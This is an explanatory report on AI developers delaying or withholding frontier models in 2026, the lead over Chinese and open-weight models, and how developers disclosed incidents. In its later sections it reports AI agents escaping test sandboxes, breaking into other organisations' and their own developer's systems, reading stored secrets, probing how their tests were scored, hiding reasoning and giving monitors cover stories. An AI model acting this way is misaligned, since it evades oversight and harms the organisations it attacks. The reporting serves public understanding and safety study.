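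Restrictions like this have tended to be temporary. In 2019 OpenAI called its language model GPT-2 too risky for general release because people might use it to mass-produce propaganda, and far more capable models are now in everyday use. Some people therefore doubt the newer warnings, but if little misuse follows a release, that doesn't necessarily mean the developer was wrong to wait and study how people might misuse the model. The argument for waiting is strongest with open-weight models. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed one for extra safety tests, its second delay within weeks. Samaa TV reported Altman's explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

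Zuckerberg's claim that Meta held back its Muse agent for months to make it safer is harder to assess, because Meta gave outsiders little information to distinguish a safety delay from any other kind. Meta has delayed other releases for more ordinary reasons. In March 2026 it postponed a model code-named Avocado because it trailed rivals on internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing, according to *Meta Is Delaying Its ‘Superintelligent’ AI Model After Performance Issues* (Small, 2026). Meta released Muse Spark in April, then repeatedly delayed the service that would let outside developers build on it. The Miami Herald reported that the only reasons to emerge were bugs and infrastructure problems. These delays don't contradict Zuckerberg, who was describing an agent and not these earlier models.

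Reporting on the OpenAI and Anthropic delays mentions no comparable case at Google DeepMind or xAI. Rojas noted that Google updated its Gemini models throughout the year. Either company might have held a model back without announcing it, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence of how careful they are.

### What Anthropic did in November

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next frontier model's pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic will use the time to make its weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment,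 and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, after moving dozens in recent months.

Some news reports described the training delay as a pause in releasing the model, but Anthropic had made a separate decision about releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing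 and strengthened its controls. Amodei did not name the models in that passage, and Anthropic had released two new models three weeks earlier, so outsiders can't easily tell which launches were delayed or by how much.

Under the last measure, Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei called this an experiment. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic has not adopted on its own. Anthropic itself judges whether a model advances the frontier and whether a project counts as capabilities research. The second judgement could be difficult because a better training method can make a model both safer and more capable.

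### Why an unreleased model still matters

A developer that holds back a finished model can still use it for its own research. If it keeps the model from the public for three months and its researchers work 20% faster with the model's help, they do 3.6 months' worth of research in that time. The developer may therefore have its next model sooner.

| Decision | Length | What could continue inside the company |
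| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI pauses some frontier training | Two weeks, longer for some large runs | Smaller-scale training, once the two weeks were over |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | Until its filters improve | Research with the unreleased models, within internal limits |
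| Anthropic keeps new models out of capabilities research | 14 days for each model | The same research with older models |

In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system it called Model 2. Its staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, data generation and work by AI agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but did not present this as a safety measure. It said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to sell, so an unreleased model has not necessarily been held back for safety.

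There is also evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reported. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

Keeping a model internal also does little to prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has suggested that public release should no longer be the main safety checkpoint, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). OpenAI has moved some way in this direction, and its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff start using it.

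### What six weeks of delay would buy

In a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, Anthropic's six-week training postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The group uses a computer model of how AI progress could accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. To find the effect of a delay, its forecasters compare when AI reaches a given level in the model with and without the delay. The results vary widely depending on their assumptions about AI research, so they report the median.

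The result is so small mainly because the estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. The company still has its current models and its computers, and its researchers can still look for better training methods. When they start the postponed run in January, they may be able to train a better model than they could have in November. They mostly lose the extra help the new model would have given them during those six weeks.

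A rough calculation, much simpler than the group's own, shows how going without a new model for 42 days can set researchers back by only two or three. If the model would make research 6% faster, they could have done the same work in 39.6 days with it, so they lose about 2.4 days of progress. If it would make research twice as fast, they lose 21 days. The small estimate is therefore plausible only if each new model makes research modestly faster than the previous one did.

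Amodei expects a bigger effect. He acknowledges in a footnote, quoted by Rojas, that smaller-scale research will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". He calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters could both be right, because he is talking about Anthropic's lead over its competitors and they are talking about when AI becomes dangerous. If a model reaches customers six weeks late, Anthropic may lose a lot of business even though its research has hardly slowed.

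The 14-day wait could slow development more than the six-week delay, because Anthropic would repeat it for every new frontier model. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept to it while AI research accelerated, it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, even those a company might not count as a new frontier model.

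Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the total delay would be modest. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for Anthropic to lose control, in which case six 14-day waits would add 84 days.

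These forecasters want a much bigger slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland thinks AI research should pause as soon as possible, and Häggström wants companies to stop even if their rivals don't. Gould and Bostock also conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

Limiting the computing power used for research might slow AI development. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration of AI by a year. In their example of a company without a cap, the share is 64%. Unlike a wait, a cap slows the research itself, whichever models the researchers use.

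Postponing a training run can be useful even if it barely delays dangerous capabilities. For example, Anthropic could prevent a disaster by spending the six weeks protecting its weights from theft. The estimate of 2 to 3 days also covers only the effect of postponing the training run. Moving more than 100 engineers to safety work could slow Anthropic's capabilities research further and help safety research catch up.

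### Models that may never be safe to release

Some employees think delays of a few weeks will not be enough. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that many people at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said these models are far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

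Some staff think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Researchers and other employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profits before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and cited delays in pretraining. Six days later, Amodei announced the postponement publicly.

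Because the sources are anonymous, it is hard to know how common these doubts are among the companies' thousands of employees. But in the replies Mills reports, neither company denied having models it could not yet release safely.

Anthropic also identifies the main weakness of keeping models internal in its answer. If a company can't control a model, restricting it to employees leaves it where it could do most to speed up AI research. A company could also make money from an internal model. Mills describes giving outsiders some of the benefits through products for business, science or mathematics, without giving them the model itself. Such a company would have less commercial pressure to make the model safe enough for the public, and fewer outsiders could notice its faults.

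### Caution or commerce?

A developer can also have commercial reasons to delay. Running a large model for millions of customers takes a lot of computing power, so a company without enough might limit access and call this caution. One could suspect this of Mythos, because cost was among the main complaints about the initial release of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Postponing a training run can also free computers for paying customers. Most of Anthropic's computing budget goes to research, so shifting even a little of it to customers would give the company much more to sell.

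But a shortage of computing power does not explain the rest of what Anthropic did in November. It is moving engineers to safety work, including some from the inference teams that run its models for users, and a company struggling to serve its customers would want to keep those engineers where they are. The 14-day wait also saves little computing power, because researchers can use older models in the meantime.

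Delays can also be good publicity. A company that warns that its model is too dangerous to release is also telling investors how powerful the model is. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, but the cause is hard to identify because rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic also had critics to answer. Nolan reported that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

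Safety explains OpenAI's August pause more easily than money does. The company was preparing for a stock market listing and competing with Anthropic for customers when it stopped training that it presumably wanted to finish. It also described what it had changed before it restarted. Still, one of its models had just broken into another company's systems, and any business might stop after such an accident to avoid another.

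No such accident forced Anthropic's decision in November, so that delay is a better test of its willingness to give something up. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts its own interests, and that at other times it has less choice than outsiders can see.

January will be only a partial test, because Amodei's condition for starting the run is that Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress. If the company starts on schedule, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it met its own standard or decided it could not wait any longer.

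## Can some developers slow down if Chinese and open-weight developers do not?

Amodei thinks American developers can slow down, but only by as much as their lead allows. In September he wrote that if they slowed by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them and threaten national security. Berkowitz quoted the passage and added that nobody in China was having similar doubts about speed.

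Chinese developers and open-weight developers raise different problems, though people often treat them as one group because the best open-weight models are Chinese. A Chinese state project could keep a powerful model secret and use it against other countries. An open-weight model can be downloaded by anyone, including criminals and American companies.

### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose the leaders are three months ahead and cut their speed in half, while everyone behind them continues at full speed. The followers gain half a month on them every month and catch up after six. By then the leaders have made three months of progress instead of six, so they have delayed their best models by three months, the length of their lead. If the lead is L months and the leaders slow to a fraction r of full speed, the followers catch up after L/(1 − r) months.

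| Leaders' speed | Months to catch up from 3 behind | Months to catch up from 6.5 behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 3 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 13 |
| 80% | 15 | 32.5 |

The two leads, 3 and 6.5 months, are roughly the late-2026 estimates of how far the best Chinese open-weight models trail in general ability and in hacking. A gentler slowdown makes a lead last longer, but in every row the progress the leaders give up equals their lead. Neither lead is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for, so by his own argument American companies can't get that much time unless China slows down too.

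Some developers could slow down much more than they have, even if Chinese and open-weight developers do not. Anthropic's six-week postponement would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over Chinese developers if it delayed the whole frontier by six weeks. If it delayed the frontier by only two to three days, as Lifland estimates, it would use up almost none of that lead. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason to avoid delays of this size. Competition among American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart, better explains their reluctance to slow down.

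Leading developers also have to choose when to slow down. If they use up their lead now, they won't have it when their models reach the most dangerous levels, and they may need the time more then.

### Why the estimates differ

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI ability. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

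Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. An average depends less on the date chosen. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.

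The estimate of six to seven months comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published on October 16, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. It covers hacking ability and a different model, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). The choice of model and date could therefore explain some of the difference between three months and six or seven.

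Open-weight models are also not always furthest behind in hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the earlier GLM-5.2, released in June, with American models. GLM-5.2's general ability was similar to that of a model six months older, but its hacking ability matched that of a model only four months older.

Developers can also make a gap look smaller by preparing for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong analyzing 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Private questions are harder to train on, so the larger gap may better reflect how open models perform on unfamiliar work.

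All these estimates leave out unreleased models. American developers have had much stronger models internally, which suggests that their lead is longer than the public scores indicate. But Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, so the true lead could be longer or shorter.

### Is a lead on tests a lead in dangerous abilities?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

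In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) linked this to a common industry view that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes cope less well with unfamiliar problems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI was more cautious because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks and couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't carry out a long plan.

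A model can be good enough for an attacker without being the best. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making a cheap rival look dangerous. But Epoch AI, which does not sell models, reports in *Open-weight models* that it also got GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

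A lead helps against hacking mainly by giving defenders time. Anthropic's partners used its first Mythos model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. If the leading companies slow down and their followers don't, defenders will get the next such model later while attackers get theirs on schedule, so defenders will have a shorter head start. A slowdown could therefore make hacking harder to defend against, even as it gives the leading companies more time to learn how to control their own models.

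### Would the followers slow down too?

The table above assumes that followers work at the same speed whatever the leaders do, which is probably too pessimistic. Followers can read the leaders' research, see which ideas are worth trying and train their own models on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. If the leaders slowed down, followers would have to wait longer for new models to distil.

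Suppose half of the followers' progress depends on the leaders in this way. If the leaders drop to half speed, the followers drop to three-quarters speed and take 12 months to close a three-month gap, instead of six. The leaders can then give up six months of progress before the followers catch up. In general, if a share d of the followers' progress depends on the leaders, a lead of L months allows L/(1 − d) months of delay. For a three-month lead to allow a full year of delay, three-quarters of the followers' progress would have to depend on the leaders.

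Outsiders can't measure that share well. In August, Zhipu announced that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is the later stage, when developers teach a model to reason, write code or work as an agent. Copying a stronger model's answers can help a lot at this stage, but so can reinforcement learning on a company's own tasks. Moonshot attributed the improvements in K3.1 Pro to much more computing power for reinforcement learning, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). If that is the main cause, Moonshot could keep improving its models for some time without a new American model to copy.

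The size of the gap between leaders and followers also suggests that the followers' progress depends partly on the leaders. Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months on average in October 2025 and four months the following May, and Raschka's figure this December is about three. Amodei says the leaders have been advancing drastically faster since the summer, so followers should have fallen further behind if they had kept to their old speed. Either the leaders' progress is helping the followers speed up, or both groups are speeding up for the same reason, such as using AI to write their code. In the second case, the followers would not slow down much if the leaders did.

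Chinese developers are also short of chips. About 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and US export controls contribute to that difference. Having fewer chips makes it harder for Chinese companies to catch up or to move ahead alone, so chip controls can preserve or lengthen a lead. But Chinese companies can still make full use of the chips they have when American companies hold back, whereas distillation makes a follower's speed depend on the leader's.

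### What Chinese developers do about safety

Chinese developers publish much less about dangerous AI abilities than the leading American companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence gathered up to June 3, found that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not published a safety framework. Its reviewers criticized all three for leaving the most serious risks to government regulation, calling this "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. They did not grade Moonshot.

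At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, along with Mistral and most of the leading American developers. The signatories promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Zhipu had still not done so more than a year after that deadline. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu joined other Chinese companies in a domestic pledge to be more open about their models and test them for dangers.

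Chinese law already requires some checks before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A technical standard used in these assessments lists 31 risks, most of them about political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The 2023 rules also exempt research and internal use that does not provide a service to the public in China, so they don't address the danger of an unreleased model escaping control.

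Within these limits, the four companies behave quite differently.

**Zhipu** often publishes powerful models and advertises their capabilities. It titled its August announcement *Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities*. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but seemed harder to trick or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers, and Zhipu was the only one of the three to answer their survey.

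Moonshot took an unusual precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It offered the model through its own apps in October and didn't publish the weights until November 4, so it had time to withdraw the model if necessary. It also cut hacking material from the training data, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This protects an open-weight model better than training it to refuse, because users can easily undo refusals but have to put in real work to teach a missing skill.

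Kimi was still dangerous despite the precaution. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's restricted June model on the institute's new simulated networks. Kimi refused none of the tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi might have been more dangerous without the cuts, but only Moonshot could compare the two versions.

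**DeepSeek** competes mainly on price. In AISI's July tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was less capable. It sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek rated the built-in safety of its R1 model as moderate and recommended adding a separate system to control risks.

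**Alibaba** publishes its Qwen models in many sizes and sells cloud computing that customers can use to run them. The Qwen team works on the models' safety, and a separate security team adds a second layer of protection. The reviewers found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

Companies like these have agreed to test for some dangers and can be persuaded or forced to test for more. Moonshot even cut some of its model's abilities without an agreement with American rivals, though such steps are still far from slowing down.

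### The argument over open weights

On July 24, soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Nvidia, Microsoft and many other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter asking American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". By August 3, more than 270 organisations had signed, including Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to prevent a government ban or limits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

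The signatories argue that open weights let more people find faults. They compare open weights with open-source software, which runs most of the internet and which thousands of programmers have inspected. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to see what it does. Outsiders can still run experiments on open weights that would require the owner's permission on a closed model, and AISI relies on such access for some of its safety research. But if outsiders find a serious fault, the developer can't send a correction to every copy.

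A stronger argument for open-weight models is that they help defenders. A hospital or a small software company may not get early access to a restricted model, and it may not want to send its private code to an American AI company. With an open-weight model, it can look for flaws on its own computers. But defenders have to install a fix on every system, while an attacker needs only one system without it. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, for example, the model used the published fixes as instructions for the attack.

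The letter also warns that a few closed models would concentrate power in a few companies. Open weights make it harder for one company to raise prices, change a model without warning or cut off a customer, but they spread power less widely than "open" suggests. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people would have to rent machines from a cloud company, and the letter's signatories include several of the largest cloud companies and Nvidia, which sells the chips.

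The main argument against open weights is that the developer permanently loses control of them. The signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They answer that closed models can also leak or fail. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can still switch off its own copy.

Nathan Lambert, who researches, writes about and defends open models, has recently become less sure about the danger they pose. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had been open-weight in April, because little had changed since GLM-5.3 reached a similar level. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right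 word. Finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack, and neither the disclosures nor the hacks that followed prove that open-weight models caused them. The evidence so far fits a costly period of repairs better than a collapse, but it covers only a few months and is of little use for judging the risk from biological weapons, where defenders can't simply install an update.

Holding back closed models is still useful if the delay gives defenders even four months with a better model than attackers have. Some people, including Uren in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), conclude that it has become pointless. Their argument gets stronger as that lead shrinks.

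Three days after the letter, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. He did not ask for a blanket ban. The measures he proposed would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. The letter's signatories had their own interests too. Signing did not oblige them to publish a model, and Google and OpenAI signed while keeping their best models closed.

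### Mistral, Meta and the advantages of being behind

Mistral has a clearer commercial reason to support open weights. A business or government that can run a model itself does not have to trust an American company or Mistral. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. The company signed the Seoul commitments too, but in July the reviewers were still urging it to publish a full safety framework.

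Meta has changed its mind more than once about releasing its models openly. It published its Llama models from 2023 onward, and Zuckerberg explained why in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, calls the essay one of the clearest explanations of Meta's decision. Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta's business, unlike those of its closed rivals, did not depend on selling access to models, so Meta could give them away without losing much revenue. It would also avoid depending on a competitor's technology.

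A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as models approached superintelligence. Meta then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. By July it had signed the open-weights letter, and Zuckerberg was describing widely available "personal superintelligence" as a protection against control by a few companies and governments. In August Meta resumed publishing weights, starting with the small Muse Glimmer models.

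Safety concerns and business interests could equally well explain why Meta publishes small models more readily than large ones. A company that is behind can use free models to attract developers and push down its rivals' prices, but a company with the best model would be giving away something it could sell. None of the companies with the most advanced models publishes the weights of its best one.

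A Chinese developer that took the lead would face the same temptation to stop publishing its models. If it kept publishing them, American companies could download and build on them, so being overtaken would hurt those companies much less than Amodei's argument implies. The national security danger he describes would come mostly from a closed Chinese model.

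## How much do developers disclose about risks and incidents?

Most of what outsiders know about the dangers of frontier models comes from what developers choose to tell them. Only Moonshot can say how dangerous Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been without its cuts, and most of the tests companies run before a release are just as hard for outsiders to repeat. Between July and September 2026, however, the public learned that models from four American developers had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The four companies handled the news very differently, so these cases are a better guide to their openness than their policies are.

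### What each developer publishes

A system card usually reports how a model did on tests of dangerous capabilities, how it behaved and what safeguards the developer added. Some companies also publish a behaviour specification, which describes how they want the model to act, and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies for its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, using evidence gathered up to June 3.

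| Developer | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Behaviour specification and system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Well documented, with strong tests for automated research and misalignment | Both |
| OpenAI | Well documented, covering the broadest range of risks | Specification only |
| Google DeepMind | Well documented, but with less detailed model cards | Neither |
| Meta | More tests than before, but none for manipulation | Neither |
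| xAI | Large gaps, including no data on automated research | Some system prompts |
| Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | Little or nothing | Neither |

Even the best-documented companies leave out important evidence. None of the nine had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute examined. In such a trial, researchers give the model to some volunteers but not others, then compare how well the two groups do on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Without one, readers can learn from a system card how many hard questions a model answers, but not how much more a person could do with its help.

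Companies also disclose little about the risks of models that only their own staff use. Of the nine companies, only OpenAI explained how its external testing relates to internal use. It said that this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which is worrying, but readers can't tell whether the other eight do better.

A system card is much less useful if it is published after people have started using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card about six weeks later. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so similar delays now carry a legal risk. But a report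 published on time can still lack detail, and one of the institute's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment this summer.

Companies follow different rules when they disclose risks to investors. Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important risk, so lawyers tend to list almost everything that could go wrong. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks" in its prospectus, but investors can't tell from that phrase how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Its November statement that it had crossed its threshold for automated research was more informative, but apparently appeared only in a securities filing, which few members of the public would read.

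### The break-ins of 2026

All the break-ins happened while developers or their contractors were measuring how well models could hack, usually with the ordinary safeguards switched off. The models were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In the other three companies' tests, an environment from the security firm Irregular was connected to the internet by mistake.

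| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | How the public found out | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | July, with earlier signs from May | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | Anthropic, in late July | Anthropic on July 30 | Agreement with METR |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic in September | Agreement with METR |
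| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Press report, which Meta confirmed on August 5 | None reported |
| Google | May | Irregular told Google in late July | *The Wall Street Journal* in September | None reported |

OpenAI went public quickly once it understood what had happened. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 led its staff to the agents' activity. They connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced this the day after. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on July 16, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI could therefore have expected investigators to trace the attack to it eventually, so its announcement is weaker evidence of candour than if it had disclosed an incident nobody else had noticed.

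OpenAI's August 26 technical report is stronger evidence, because it lists mistakes that outsiders could hardly have discovered. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI also reported that the agents had broken into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, and that its training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour.

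OpenAI also had to clarify its first account. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described one of the models involved as "pre-release". A week later, it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and disclosed that the agents had entered accounts on four other services.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, checked part of OpenAI's account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from their report, though METR wrote that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions.

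METR's investigation mostly covered one week in July. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself and how the company had investigated. METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so it couldn't confirm the claims in it. OpenAI had first described the agents as looking for the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

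METR acknowledged in a footnote that its researchers knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but an invited investigator will probably choose gentler words than one who doesn't need to be invited back.

### Anthropic's first account and its second

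Anthropic had more opportunity to stay silent, because the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began searching its test records on July 23, after OpenAI's announcement, and found three cases by the next day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organisations.

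This disclosure was candid, but Anthropic had not looked for such incidents until a competitor's accident prompted it to. The earliest of the three cases dated from April. Its first explanation was also too flattering to itself. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mostly in the test setup. It listed several ways in which they were less worrying than OpenAI's, and was partly reassured that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real.

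By September Anthropic had changed its mind about much of this. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the incidents, changing the evidence to see whether the models would act differently. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly. The newest model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said.

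Anthropic now considers this behaviour more serious than anything it had reported in its system cards. The cards had described milder forms of the same faults, but the tests behind them did not indicate that a model would go this far. A developer can disclose only the problems it finds, so even an honest developer's system card may leave out the most dangerous ones.

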